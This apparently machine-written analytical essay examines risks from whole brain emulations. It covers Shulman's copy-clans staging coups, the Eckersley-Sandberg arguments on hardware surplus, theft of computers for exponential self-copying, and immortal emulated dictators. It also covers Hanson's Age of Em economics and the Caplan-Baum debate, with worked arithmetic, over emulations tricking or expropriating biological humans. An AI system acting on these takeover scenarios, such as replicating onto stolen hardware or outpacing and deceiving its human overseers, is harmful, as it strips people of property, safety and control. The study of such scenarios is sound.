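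These objections are strong against the prediction that superorganisms would take over the economy, but weaker against a coup. Guards and soldiers need less originality than engineers do, so a clan would lose little by using copies of one saved version for these jobs. Contracts also depend on someone to enforce them, and the sides in a coup are fighting over who that will be. Hanson granted that workers trained for the same range of tasks would often be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and would therefore find it a little easier to agree. If those workers were a country's police, they might be a large enough group to seize the state, despite being far smaller than civilisation.

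### World government by joint inspection

Shulman thought that superorganisms could also make peace. Treaties to restrict dangerous technologies often fail because no country wants foreign inspectors in its laboratories. He proposed inspection teams made up of copies from each signatory's ruling clan. The team would run inside an open-source program that protected its members from tampering. All the inspectors would see the same sensory feeds, and any one could warn the outside world of a violation. Their messages would be public and too short to hide a code. After each period of work, the inspectors would return to an earlier saved state and forget any military secrets they had seen.

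With enough members, such a coalition would become a singleton. Shulman expected emulations to want one because unrestrained competition might be ruinous even for them. A clan might have to adopt a software change that made its members more productive but risked driving them mad or altering their values, because a rival that took the same risk and succeeded would undercut it and drive it out of existence. Competition to settle space could lead colonists to spend nearly all their resources on travelling faster, leaving little for lives worth living.

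He concluded that superorganisms would raise the risk of a singleton with bad values and lower the risk of uncontrolled competition, but he gave no probability for either. The scheme also leaves biological humans weak, because the inspectors are copies from the clans in the ruling coalition. Unless one of those clans represents biological humans, the treaty could keep the peace among emulations while letting them dominate everyone else.

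Shulman's remedy was to choose and test the first emulations carefully, so that the eventual coalition would have decent aims. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) adds that the first person copied should know AI research well, understand its dangers, and have no brain injury or mental disorder. This would help only while one project had a clear lead. If ten projects each copied somebody different, competition would favour the most productive clan, whatever its character. Careful selection would also take time, though less than Shulman's treaty would.

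### How many emulations on the first day?

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) ask what would make the arrival of emulations more or less dangerous, and what policy could do about it. In their abstract, they give emulation a "non-zero chance" of appearing during the next century but don't estimate the probability of catastrophe. Instead, they rank situations as safer or more dangerous. Like Hanson in 1994, they think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because processors would be slower and its effects more gradual.

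The 2026 forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* roughly estimates that each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s (a type of Nvidia chip used for AI) and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. If an emulation needed 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, and the first project to succeed had 2 million chips, it could run 100 emulations at $40,000 an hour each. If scanning took much longer, and computing power was 1,000 times more plentiful and 1,000 times cheaper by the time it succeeded, the project could run 100,000 emulations at $40 an hour each.

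| | Scarce hardware | Hardware 1,000 times more plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, measured in H100s | 2 million | 2 billion |
| Emulations on the first day | 100 | 100,000 |
| Cost of one emulation per hour | $40,000 | $40 |

In the scarce case, almost nobody would lose a job, because an emulation would cost far more than the person it replaced. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the price would take about twenty years to fall to $40 an hour. Governments would have that time to write laws, test security and watch how the first hundred emulations behaved. In the plentiful case, emulations could compete with skilled workers from the start, and one organisation would have a workforce equivalent to a large army's.

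Sandberg measured the same effect in his 2014 model by calculating how many emulations a million dollars' worth of hardware could run when emulation first succeeded. When computing power was the last requirement to be met, the number was between 0.001 and 1, because the first emulation then uses the project's whole budget, which the model sets at between a million and a billion dollars. When scanning or neuroscience came last, results below 1,000 were the most typical, but in a quarter of the cases the number reached several billion or more. Those extreme cases occur when the brain turns out to be simple and computing has improved for decades. Sandberg did not know how plausible they were, and he described many of the model's inputs as his own guesses.

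How much warning society got would also depend on whether hardware or neuroscience came last. If hardware came last, researchers would already have emulated small animals and would be waiting for computers large enough to run a human brain. 80,000 Hours similarly expects roundworms to be emulated well before people. If neuroscience came last, Sandberg thought the breakthrough could come after outsiders had seen no progress for a long time and had stopped paying attention. Researchers would probably still emulate animals first, but with ample hardware they might get from a mouse to a human quickly.

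The case for hurrying research on scanning and neuroscience is limited, because faster research brings emulation forward only if one of them is the bottleneck. In Sandberg's main set of simulations, hardware was the last requirement to be met 56 per cent of the time, and in those cases earlier scans would have gone unused until computers caught up. With another set of data on computing costs, the figure was 32 per cent. Speeding up the research in a given world reduces the surplus of hardware, but an early arrival would not show that the surplus was small, because the runs in which scanning or neuroscience came last tended to be early ones.

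Chips have also become much more plentiful since 2014. Large AI data centres now contain more than 40,000 H100s, the top of the forum post's range. If that estimate is roughly right, the hardware for a first emulation already exists. The largest piece of human brain mapped in the necessary detail, however, is less than a millionth of the whole. Each year that chips improve faster than scanning makes the gradual arrival that Eckersley and Sandberg hoped for less likely. Electricity supply might still slow the arrival of emulations, because in some of Sandberg's scenarios the earliest ones would need more power than the whole world then generated, and power stations take years to build.

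### Scanning before understanding

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscience fully understands them. Scans could then accumulate in storage, so there would be a larger initial population of emulations when somebody learned how to run them. If the scans came from many different people, no single clan would start with a monopoly. If scanning came last, the first successful scan could be used immediately, and the person scanned could be copied many times before anybody else was ready. Sandberg notes the same danger in his model, where a few brains may then serve as templates for many emulations.

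The policy increases variety but reduces warning time, because neuroscience then comes last, which is the order most likely to take society by surprise, possibly with a large surplus of hardware. Ownership of the stored scans also matters, since a thousand scanned people offer little protection if one company holds all the files and decides which to run. Eckersley and Sandberg call this prediction weaker than their claim about timing and more dependent on the scenario, and these difficulties suggest that they were right.

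*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, somewhat supports the same order for a different reason. Mapping the brain's connections without working out how it learns might be less useful to people building other kinds of powerful AI. Its author believes this only "a little bit".

### Stealing computers

An emulation depends on its computer as a person depends on food, a home and a body. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore emphasise what they call property rights in CPU cycles, meaning an owner's ability to control what runs on their processors. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce these rights, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if processing time is ultimately easy to steal.

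Stealing computers would be so dangerous because emulations could run copies of themselves on the stolen machines, and the copies could then steal more. Suppose that a clan of 100 emulations breaks into enough machines each day to increase its numbers by 10 per cent. It doubles in about a week and passes 100,000 in a little over ten weeks, without buying any hardware. Nor would the clan have to find willing helpers, as a human thief might, because its new members would already know the plan and want it to succeed.

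An attacker could also delete the emulations on a captured machine and use the undamaged hardware, whereas a bomb would destroy part of what the attacker wanted. Whoever struck first might leave the victim unable to retaliate. Eckersley raised this problem in the 2015 interview, saying that groups of emulations that feared one another might have reasons to attack first and that the fighting could escalate unexpectedly. Attempts at defence could make matters worse, since a team that studies how to break into its own computers also learns how to break into those of other groups.

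Biological leaders would struggle to control such a crisis. If they took an hour to assemble for a meeting, emulations running 1,000 times faster than humans would have nearly six weeks to argue, plan or fight. Humans' savings would also be at risk. Even if no parliament had passed a law against them, people who had followed Hanson's advice and bought shares in firms that owned computers would find that the firms owned nothing of value.

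One scenario in the 2014 paper is titled "The Attacker Always Wins", according to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on a science-fiction forum. That is an extreme case, because defenders can disconnect their most important machines, keep backups offline and cut the power to a captured building. An intruding emulation would also need 20,000 H100s, on the hardware estimate above, and the operators of a data centre would notice that. If each chip became 1,000 times more powerful, the same emulation would need only twenty and could hide much more easily, so plentiful hardware and weak security make each other more dangerous.

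Eckersley spent much of his career working on encryption at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. He told Open Philanthropy that engineers could build computers that stayed encrypted at every level, but that nobody did because they were less convenient. Cloud companies usually decrypted data to work on it. Anyone who controlled a computer that did this could inspect and copy an emulation running on it.

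Cloud companies have since begun renting out processors that keep a program's memory encrypted while it runs. In 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to the machine could defeat several of these protections with cheap equipment. By 2026 AI systems could also find and exploit software flaws that had once required skilled human attackers. Defenders can use the same systems to find flaws first, but a repair protects only those who install it, and much of the world's equipment runs old software. It is still unclear whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage in the long run, but recent experience makes it harder to assume that computers will be secure by the time anyone has an emulation to run on them.

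### Whether to publish the technology

Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on secrecy depends on whether the computers that run emulations can be kept secure. If the computers can be secured, they think open technology would be safer, because many countries and firms could then make emulations at about the same time, and none would have a long period alone with an army of copies. Outsiders could also search the published code for mistakes. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness may be more dangerous, because a gang that can steal computers but cannot build an emulation would find the technology it lacks on the internet.

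They thought some arguments favoured the hopeful view of security, and tentatively recommended open science and free software. But publication can't be undone, whereas a project that keeps its methods secret can still publish them after its computers' security has survived some years of attack. Secrecy may, however, give one group the lead that openness was meant to prevent, so a delay makes sense only if outsiders can inspect the group's work in the meantime.

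The advice to publish emulation software, which would let many people compete, need not cover brain scans. Publishing a person's scan would let anyone copy her, coerce her or search her memories.

### Rulers who never die

A seizure of power would be a smaller catastrophe if it ended when the person who carried it out died. Many tyrannies have softened around the time of the ruler's death. Soviet terror eased after Stalin died in 1953, and China began to open its economy within a few years of Mao's death in 1976. Shulman, citing the economist Bryan Caplan's 2008 chapter on totalitarianism, counts a permanent totalitarian regime as an existential risk in its own right. Emulation would remove several of the usual reasons totalitarian regimes end.

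The ruler would not die of old age, so there would be no succession struggle. His officials would not retire either. In an ordinary dictatorship, younger people, some of whom do not believe in the cause, gradually replace the founders. If a regime kept restarting its police from one saved file, an officer who began work two centuries later would be as loyal as the first.

An illustrative calculation shows how much this might matter. Suppose that an ordinary dictatorship faces a succession every twenty years, with a 20 per cent chance each time that the system collapses or reforms. Suppose also that it faces a hazard of 0.5 per cent a year from everything else, such as rebellion, defeat in war or economic failure. Its chance of lasting 200 years is

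0.8¹⁰ × 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.11 × 0.37 ≈ 4 per cent.

An emulated ruler who never needs a successor removes the first factor, which makes the regime's chance of survival nine times as high, at about 37 per cent. After 1,000 years, the chance would still be below 1 per cent. To last indefinitely, the regime would also have to push the remaining hazard towards zero. It would have to watch everyone closely enough to prevent rebellion and have no foreign rivals strong enough to defeat it. Permanent tyranny therefore requires something like a singleton.

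Resetting people to earlier versions would also bring weaknesses. A ruler who restarted from an old file to keep his mind flexible would have to rely on records, or on advisers who remembered more than he did and might not tell him everything. Police who never learned anything new would struggle against methods of resistance that nobody had foreseen when their file was saved. If opponents stole that file, they could run copies of the regime's standard officer, try bribes, arguments and deceptions on them until one worked, and then use it on all the regime's officers at once.

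## Hanson's Age of Em: biological humans as retirees, 2016

In 1994 Hanson advised people to own things, which only helps if owners keep what they own. In *The Age of Em* (Oxford University Press, 2016), he works out in detail what the world might be like if they do. He keeps his earlier assumptions that copying is cheap, the brain is poorly understood and markets are lightly regulated, and applies ordinary physics, economics and sociology to them. In a passage that the economics website Econlib quotes, he says he aims to find what is likely to happen "if no special effort is made to avoid it". The scenario therefore leaves out most of what governments might do to protect people.

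In *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Sandberg quotes Hanson's odds for his scenario. Hanson put the chance of an exact match at much less than one in a thousand, but he expected his analysis to be a useful guide in at least 30 per cent of the futures in which his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10 per cent of all futures. These figures don't measure how likely biological humans are to survive or keep their property.

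### Life outside the cities

In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson puts the number of emulations at many billions, perhaps trillions, most of them copies of the thousand or so people best suited to the work. They live in a few tall, hot cities, where computers and cooling pipes each take up about half the space. Conditions there might be toxic to biological humans, so humans live far away.

In Hanson's scenario, a typical emulation runs about 1,000 times faster than a human brain, so it experiences nearly three years in a calendar day. He thinks the human world would look much as it did before, because the era would be over before people had time to adapt to it. Most of the changes people noticed would come from outside the human world, such as wars, new products, and sudden movements in interest rates and land rents.

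Hanson estimates that once emulations of about 1,000 different people were competing for jobs, almost all wages would fall to within a factor of four of the cost of running an emulation. Biological humans could then no longer earn a living, and people of every age would have to retire at about the same time. *The Age of Em* says emulations would feel grateful to biological humans but would not respect them, because humans would be slow and bad at most jobs.

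Bryan Caplan, Hanson's fellow economist at George Mason University, doubts Hanson's claim that biological humans would be "marginalized". In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan (2016) argues that nobody would call today's foragers marginalized if they owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's assets. He compares biological humans to shareholders, who do none of the work but are "ultimately in charge". Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that humans could indeed own most of the emulation economy for a while and decide how its spare resources were spent. He had chosen his words to acknowledge the many people who complained after his talks that humans would no longer be at the centre of events.

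The comparison with shareholders overstates the power that ownership would give biological humans. Shareholders control managers by reading accounts, asking questions and voting. If biological humans did so once a year, an emulated manager running at the typical speed would experience a thousand years between meetings. Biological humans might own nearly everything and still have little say in how emulations used it.

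### An economy that doubles every month

The world economy currently doubles about every fifteen years. Hanson expects an emulation economy to double about every month, mainly because factories could make workers. In his talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), he explained that we can already make machines very quickly, but that a person with twice as many machines isn't much more productive. In a textbook model where machines account for a third of output, doubling the machines but not the workers raises output by only

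2^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 26 per cent.

Doubling both machines and workers would double output. An economy that can manufacture both can keep reinvesting what it makes without running short of workers, so its growth depends on how quickly factories can build more factories and more hardware for emulations. In Hanson's view, running emulations faster adds little to growth, because the cost rises in proportion to the speed.

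Hanson bases the figure of one month on two rough estimates. The first concerns 3D printers, some of which can print about half of their own parts in three days. A printer could copy itself in about a week if the other half took equally long, or in about five weeks if it took ten times as long. Hanson concludes that present manufacturing could reproduce itself within a few weeks to a few months.

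His second estimate comes from history. The human population doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging and every 1,000 years when they lived by farming, and the industrial economy doubles every 15 years. Growth became about 250 times faster at the first transition and 67 times faster at the second. Another jump within that range would reduce the doubling time to between three and twelve weeks. Hanson calculates a doubling time of a week to a month.

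Hanson estimates the era's length from the same history. Each earlier era lasted about seven to ten doublings, which would take less than a year at one doubling a month. Allowing for some delay, he guesses that the age of emulations might give way to something else after a year or two, which a typical emulation would experience as one or two thousand years. He told The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, that such an emulation would experience about a century during each doubling and would then need to retire.

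Hanson admits that his historical forecast rests on "poorly understood empirical regularities taken from only a few data points". In 2016 he expected the change within about a century and thought that growth might speed up over roughly five years. In a later, looser version, quoted in the essay *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, the change comes sometime in the next few centuries, takes about a decade, and leads to an economy that doubles every few months or faster.

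### Would bottlenecks prevent it?

Caplan calls monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim" and gives it a prior probability near zero. He says hundreds of real-world bottlenecks could each hold growth back, and zoning rules alone might be enough. Even the most permissive countries have many regulations, especially for technologies that threaten those in power, and natural resources and good locations would run short. If emulations were bad at even one crucial task, biological humans would have to do it at their usual pace. Caplan would be amazed if emulations even doubled the present growth rate. In a shorter assessment, *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he says the world economy will never double in a year, whatever happens with AI.

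Hanson replied that someone could have used the same argument to rule out the jumps to farming and industry. Obstacles probably did delay both, but people eventually overcame them. He also thinks the rewards for removing obstacles would be enormous, since the first city or nation to do so might soon dominate the world. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he adds that Caplan seems to accept the economic theory. Standard growth models can predict far faster growth once factories make substitutes for workers, and growth has twice sped up more than fiftyfold in less time than the economy had been taking to double.

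This is a good answer to Caplan's near-zero prior, but it doesn't establish a doubling time of one month. The printer estimate leaves out the kind of bottleneck that Caplan has in mind. Such printers can't make some of their own parts, including motors and electronics, which need long supply chains. If those parts took a hundred times as long as the printed ones, a printer would need about ten months to copy itself, and the same reasoning would imply an economy that doubled roughly once a year. That would still be far faster than Caplan thinks possible.

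Energy would also become a constraint within the era. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Earth receives about 174,000 trillion watts of sunlight, about 8,700 times as much. If energy use doubled every month, it would match all that sunlight in about thirteen months. Hanson expects the energy needed for each computing operation to fall steadily, so output could grow faster than energy use, but factories and buildings would need energy too. A reader who accepted Hanson's growth rate wrote in a comment on his reply that emulations could surround the sun with solar cells in about two years. Bottlenecks like these might not stop growth from speeding up, but they make it doubtful that monthly doubling could last as long as Hanson suggests.

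Sandberg finds the general argument fairly robust and thinks it applies equally to other forms of AI that can do human work. He calls a worker who can be copied "economic plutonium". The most defensible version of Hanson's claim is therefore that growth would become much faster, with a doubling time anywhere from weeks to several years. The difference matters a great deal to people living on their savings.

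### Who could live on their savings

If the economy doubles every month for a year, it becomes 2¹² = 4,096 times as large, and an investment of $10,000 that keeps pace grows to about $41 million. At that rate, a small difference in starting wealth can determine whether somebody who needs $3,000 a month can live off her investments. If she starts with $3,500, she has $7,000 at the end of the first month, pays her bills and keeps $4,000. After a year, she has about $2 million. If she starts with $2,500, she has $2,000 left after the first month and $1,000 after the second, and cannot pay all of her bills in the third.

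With slower growth, she would need much more. The table assumes that her investments grow as fast as the economy, that prices stay the same and that she pays her bills at the end of each month.

| Time for the economy to double | Value of $10,000 after a year, if she spends none of it | Savings needed to live on $3,000 a month indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $41 million | $3,000 |
| 1 year | $20,000 | about $50,000 |
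| 15 years | $10,500 | about $780,000 |

Growth would not become this fast overnight, and people who lost their jobs early would be in the worst position. A translator replaced by an emulation while the economy was still doubling every fifteen years might use up her savings before the boom that would have made her rich. If Caplan is right about bottlenecks, governments would have more time to respond and some humans might stay in work. But wages could still collapse in any trade that emulations could do cheaply, and people with modest savings could no longer rely on growth to make up for the lost income.

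It might also be hard to own assets that gain from the growth. A house far from the new cities might gain little, and firms that served the old economy could fail. Hanson expects clans to become important sources of finance and private firms to play a larger part. If clans financed the best new businesses themselves, ordinary investors might have no chance to buy shares in them. Hanson forecasts that the total wealth of biological humans would rise fast while their share of the world's wealth fell. An investment that doubled every two months while the economy doubled every month would turn $10,000 into $640,000 in a year, but its owner's share of the world's wealth would fall to 1/64 of its original size.

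People without assets would depend on others. *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (Baum 2017), a review in the journal Futures, quotes Hanson's judgement that they are "likely to starve". Yet by the end of the first year there would be ample resources to keep them alive. If it costs $10,000 a year to keep one person alive, supporting eight billion people would cost $80 trillion a year. That is most of today's world output of about $110 trillion, but only about 0.02 per cent of the output of an economy 4,096 times as large.

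But people would need food in the first month, when almost none of that growth had happened. If a parliament took six months to set up a pension, the economy would have grown to 64 times its original size, and the pension would come too late for many of the people it was meant to help. Governments would therefore have to arrange support beforehand. Hanson repeats his 1994 advice to own a range of assets, and recommends that policymakers encourage people to do so.

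### The hope that emulations will not rob the retired

Hanson observes that biological humans would have owned everything the emulation economy grew from, so as a group they could still be rich. He calls it "a reasonable hope" that emulations would treat them as we treat retirees. Workers today could kill retirees and take their belongings. Hanson says they don't because this would endanger the legal, financial and political systems that workers also rely on, and because many workers have personal ties to retirees.

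Today's workers also expect to grow old, whereas emulations would not expect to become biological humans. Hanson replies that emulations would expect to retire. Once its mind had grown too inflexible to compete, an emulation would have to end or move to much slower, cheaper hardware. One that had worked at 1,000 times human speed and retired to human speed would be as easy to rob as a biological human. If working emulations helped to seize the property of slower minds, they would set a precedent for seizing their own property after they retired.

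The protection is weaker if emulations can clearly distinguish their own retirees from biological humans. A clan might look after its retired members because they once worked for it and share its memories, but feel no such loyalty to biological humans. States have often confiscated one minority's property while leaving everyone else's alone, as Nazi Germany did with its Jewish citizens. Hanson states that his argument holds only if the two groups' affairs are so entangled that nobody could rob one without harming the other. He therefore recommends, as he did in 1994, that the two groups share institutions.

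His other condition is that emulations keep many direct ties to biological humans. Emulations would at least remember having been human, and a worker started from an old file might remember her parents as if she had seen them last week. But if most emulations were copies of about a thousand people, these memories would be of those people's families and friends. If each of the thousand knew 150 others well, that would be at most 150,000 people out of eight billion. Caplan expects even these ties to weaken, since emulations would develop a separate identity and social life within a few of their own generations.

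Hanson's history of past transitions gives mixed support. When modern humans replaced their relatives, all but one subspecies died out, and the Neanderthals left only a few per cent of our DNA. Foragers fared somewhat better when farming spread, as many took up farming or married into farming families. The gains from industry spread more widely still. Hanson attributes this improvement to latecomers becoming better able to copy the pioneers and to people's work becoming more interdependent. He accepts that emulation would break the trend by distributing the gains more unequally. Biological humans could not copy the pioneers without becoming emulations, and few people's emulations would find work. The emulation economy would not depend on biological labour either, so retired humans would have to rely on law and affection.

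Caplan put the risk of expropriation at around 40 per cent per calendar year. Hanson replied that Caplan had taken him to be giving more reassurance than he could offer, and that "a reasonable hope" is "quite different from 'don't worry'".

### Could cleverer emulations take the money?

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, thinks even this hope is too optimistic. He argues that if emulations are much smarter than biological humans and want profit, they will surely find ways to "trick, threaten, or otherwise entice" humans into giving up their wealth. Humans would then die out or scrape by on whatever the emulations left them. In Scientific American, he writes that he expects emulations to find a way to take all of the humans' income, and that humans would go extinct unless the emulations gave them some kind of welfare.

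Hanson answered in *Baum on Age of Em* that some people have always been much smarter than others, yet less clever people have usually kept their wealth, which has often been great. He argued that intelligence and wealth are only weakly correlated today, and that this correlation is mostly not due to clever people cheating or threatening others. Retired people, he added, also control large fortunes although they tend to be physically, mentally and socially weaker than the young.

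Competition among emulations supports Hanson here. Baum argues as though emulations all wanted to rob the same victims, but an emulation that managed human savings for a fee would lose its income if another one stole them. Biological humans could hire emulated lawyers and accountants very cheaply, but would struggle to tell whether these advisers were honest. The differences in intelligence that Hanson cites are between people who think at similar speeds, and a client who can roughly follow what her adviser is doing has some defence against him. An emulated adviser running at the typical speed would have more than eighty subjective years between monthly statements to plan and cover up a fraud.

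Emulations might be able to take human wealth legally, without fraud. Hanson thinks that one vote for each emulation would work badly, and suggests weighting votes by speed. If 100 billion emulations ran at 1,000 times human speed and each had 1,000 votes, eight billion biological humans with one vote each would cast about 0.008 per cent of the total. The emulation majority could then tax idle land, or owners who did no work, through the same legal system that Hanson regards as protecting human wealth. Sharing institutions with emulations would protect biological humans best if the constitution barred an ordinary majority from taking their basic property.

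However, extinction requires much more than a loss of wealth. Feeding all humans would take only 0.02 per cent of output, so a slight preference among emulations for keeping them alive might be enough to prevent extinction, and Hanson expects emulations to feel some gratitude. Baum's conclusion is more plausible if emulations come to want the land that humans live and farm on, or if they take humans' wealth in the first few months, before the cost of supporting humans has become trivial.

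### After a year or two

In his reply to Baum, Hanson said people should probably worry more about what comes after the age of emulations than about losing their wealth during it. He told MIT in an interview that something else may happen after a year or two, "I know not what", and that both biological humans and retired emulations would care greatly what it was.

Sandberg says the scenario might lead to something far more radical, including the futures Bostrom feared, in which competition eliminates whatever people value. Hanson can't rule this out, because his method works only while emulated minds stay much like ours. Past eras suggest that change will become still faster, and Hanson suggests that the economy of the next era might double in hours. A forty-year-old who kept all her property throughout the age of emulations could still expect to live for about forty years in the era that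 followed.

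## Caplan's estimate of expropriation and the other numbers

Caplan's figure of 40 per cent comes from the last of the ten criticisms in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Econlib, 2016). Caplan was willing to suppose that shared institutions and personal ties would restrain almost every generation of emulations, as Hanson hoped. But he objected that a calendar year would contain a great many generations, and it would take only one of them to expropriate humans.

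### From 0.5 per cent to 40 per cent

Let h be the hazard of expropriation for one generation of emulations. The chance that n generations in a row leave humans' property alone is (1 − h)ⁿ, so the chance that one of them takes it is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

Caplan supposes that h is 0.5 per cent. For 100 generations, the formula gives

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.606 = 0.394, or 39.4 per cent.

Caplan's answer of "around 40%" implies about 100 generations of emulations in one human year. He doesn't give the number of generations or their length, only that emulations experience "millennia" in that year. A hundred generations would fit if emulations ran at 3,000 times human speed and a generation lasted thirty years, or if they ran at 1,000 times and a generation lasted ten.

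Hanson's typical speed-up is 1,000, and ten years is short for a generation. With thirty-year generations, the annual risk falls to about 15 per cent. Generations could arguably be even longer, because emulations don't need to grow up and Hanson thinks they could work for about a century before their minds became too inflexible. If a generation lasts a whole working life, only ten fit into a calendar year.

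| Speed-up | Length of a generation | Generations per calendar year | Chance of expropriation in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 30 years | 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 30 years | 33 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 100 years | 10 | 5% |
| 5 | 30 years | 1/6 | 0.08% |

The speed in the last row comes from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, which estimates that emulations would run at up to about five times real time. At that speed, fewer than seven generations would pass in forty calendar years, and the total risk would be about 3 per cent. Better hardware might later make emulations much faster, but if the first ones are this slow, Caplan's multiplication would hardly matter for some years.

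The risk also depends on how long the age of emulations lasts. Hanson expects it to last a year or two. With 100 generations a year, the chance of expropriation over two years is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

### Is 0.5 per cent too high?

Caplan gives no evidence for 0.5 per cent. He writes "even if" and "only", as though he had picked a number too small for anyone to dispute. Yet the cumulative probability is very sensitive to it. A hazard of 0.05 per cent per generation gives 4.9 per cent over 100 generations, while 5 per cent gives over 99 per cent. Few people have intuitions about politics precise enough to distinguish between hazards of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 per cent.

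Caplan's estimate of 0.5 per cent per generation implies a society that is extraordinarily law-abiding by historical standards. At that rate, expropriation would happen after 200 generations on average, or 6,000 years if each generation lasts thirty. No legal system has protected anybody's property for nearly that long. Henry VIII took the English monasteries' land in the 1530s, the French revolutionaries took the Church's in 1789, and the Bolsheviks took the Russian nobility's in 1917.

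He also lists reasons to expect worse in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, where he points out that biological humans would be vastly outnumbered, own most of the wealth and contribute nothing to the economy, making them "true rentiers". However, supporting them would soon cost a tiny share of output, and emulations who wanted to be rich could usually do better by working than by robbing. These arguments could justify a hazard several times higher or lower than Caplan's, and nobody has found a way to weigh them precisely.

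### Why uncertainty lowers the answer

The formula treats h as a known quantity. Suppose instead that somebody gives even odds to two possibilities: emulations of this kind would never expropriate humans, or each generation has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. Her average hazard is still 0.5 per cent, but her chance of expropriation within 100 generations is

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.5 × 0.63 ≈ 32 per cent.

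If she is 95 per cent sure that the hazard is zero and thinks it is otherwise 10 per cent, the average is again 0.5 per cent, but the risk over the year drops to about 5 per cent. A society with the 10 per cent hazard would almost certainly expropriate humans early in the year, and the remaining generations would add little risk because it can't take the same property twice. For a given average hazard, uncertainty about the hazard always lowers the long-run risk.

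If she began with even odds and nothing happened in the first year's 100 generations, she should lower her probability that the hazard is 1 per cent to about 27 per cent. Her risk for the second year would then be about 17 per cent. At the outset, her risk over both years would be 43 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for a known hazard of 0.5 per cent.

This correction matters more for emulations than for ordinary generations because firms could restart workers from saved files. The hundredth generation would then include many of the same minds as the first, with the same consciences and much the same reasons for leaving humans alone. In the extreme case, all 100 generations would in effect make one decision, and the risk for the whole year would be 0.5 per cent. Reality would lie between this case and one in which each generation decides independently, because files would go out of date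 and be replaced, and a financial crisis or a new political movement could change the minds of people who had always left humans alone before.

### A hazard that changes over time

Caplan thinks the hazard would probably rise as emulations grew apart from humans, rather than stay constant. If it rose steadily from zero to 1 per cent over the first 100 generations, the risk in the first year would still be about 40 per cent. If it then stayed at 1 per cent, the risk in the second year would be 63 per cent.

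The hazard could also fall. Hanson expects humans' share of the world's wealth to shrink, so emulations would have less and less to gain from taking it. If the hazard started at 0.5 per cent per generation and halved at the end of every second month, the first year's risk would be about 15 per cent and later years would add almost nothing. Most of the danger would come at the beginning, when humans still own nearly everything and the institutions meant to protect them are untested.

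### Emulation years or calendar years?

Multiplying by generations makes sense if the danger grows with the emulations' experience. Resentment, political ideas and plots might well develop at the pace of that experience. Some kinds of theft could too, since a parliament of emulations could debate and pass a confiscation law in an afternoon, and a bank could transfer the shares and deposits a moment later.

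The speed of taking a farm or a city by force is limited by how fast factories can make vehicles and how fast those vehicles can cross the ground. A campaign that took one calendar month would last 83 years for emulations at the typical speed-up, so those who planned it might have retired before it ended. If physical limits allowed only twelve serious attempts a year, and each had a 0.5 per cent chance of succeeding, the annual risk would be about 6 per cent, however fast the emulations thought.

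Caplan's calculation is more convincing for expropriation than for extermination. Most of the wealth in Hanson's scenario consists of claims on the emulation economy, which exist as computer records. Humans' bodies, food and homes exist in the physical world, where emulations gain less from their speed.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that he had offered hope, not reassurance. In a rejoinder that Econlib published the same month, Caplan answered that guarantees were beside the point and that his argument implied humans were "likely to be wiped out one year into the Age of Em". He then asked whether his argument was wrong and, if so, why.

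That complaint was fair, since Hanson had not disputed the hazard, the number of generations or the multiplication. But Caplan claims more than his arithmetic supports when he restates it. His numbers put the chance of expropriation at 40 per cent, and it would pass 50 per cent only after about seventeen months. People may also survive the loss of their property.

### Why Caplan isn't worried

Caplan wrote in another post (Econlib, 2016) that robots wiping out mankind would be the worst thing that had ever happened, but that he was "not even slightly worried" about it. His 40 per cent estimate is a conditional probability, and he thinks the condition will almost certainly never hold.

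In his rejoinder, Caplan wrote that he could believe in a 1 per cent chance that emulations would emerge within a century. If they did, he thought one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance that the world economy would start doubling every month. Multiplying these gives a one in 100 million chance of both. Multiplying again by the 40 per cent chance of expropriation in the first year of such a world gives a one in 250 million chance of all three.

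But the danger he describes requires emulations with human motives to live through many generations in a calendar year. That depends mainly on how fast they run, and they could run just as fast in an economy that doubled every year, or even every ten years, as in one that doubled every month. Without the growth forecast, Caplan's other two numbers give a 0.4 per cent chance (0.01 × 0.40) that emulations will arrive within a century and expropriate humans in their first year, which would justify some worry.

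His calm must therefore come mostly from his view of who would be copied. He expects employers to choose the most robot-like people available, humble workaholics with little personal life, and says that emulations selected for docility would pose no serious threat even in the long run. He gives no probability for this. In an assessment on Econlib (2016), he adds that if he is right about this and owners treat the emulations as slaves, at least 90 per cent of the details in Hanson's book are wrong. According to Hanson's later post *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan also holds that humans would keep 100 per cent of the wealth.

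Hanson agrees that emulations might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today, but thinks they would still behave like people. He notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. That is a good reply to the idea that workaholics are hardly human, and it also undermines Caplan's confidence, because France and Germany both had revolutions in 1848. Caplan's position is also hard to reconcile with his argument that owners would drive emulations by threatening them with pain and death. Only workers who were not content to serve would need such threats, and they would have a strong motive to revolt.

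### Other estimates

Explicit estimates of extinction or takeover by emulations are rare, and the figures that turn up beside Caplan's nearly always measure something else.

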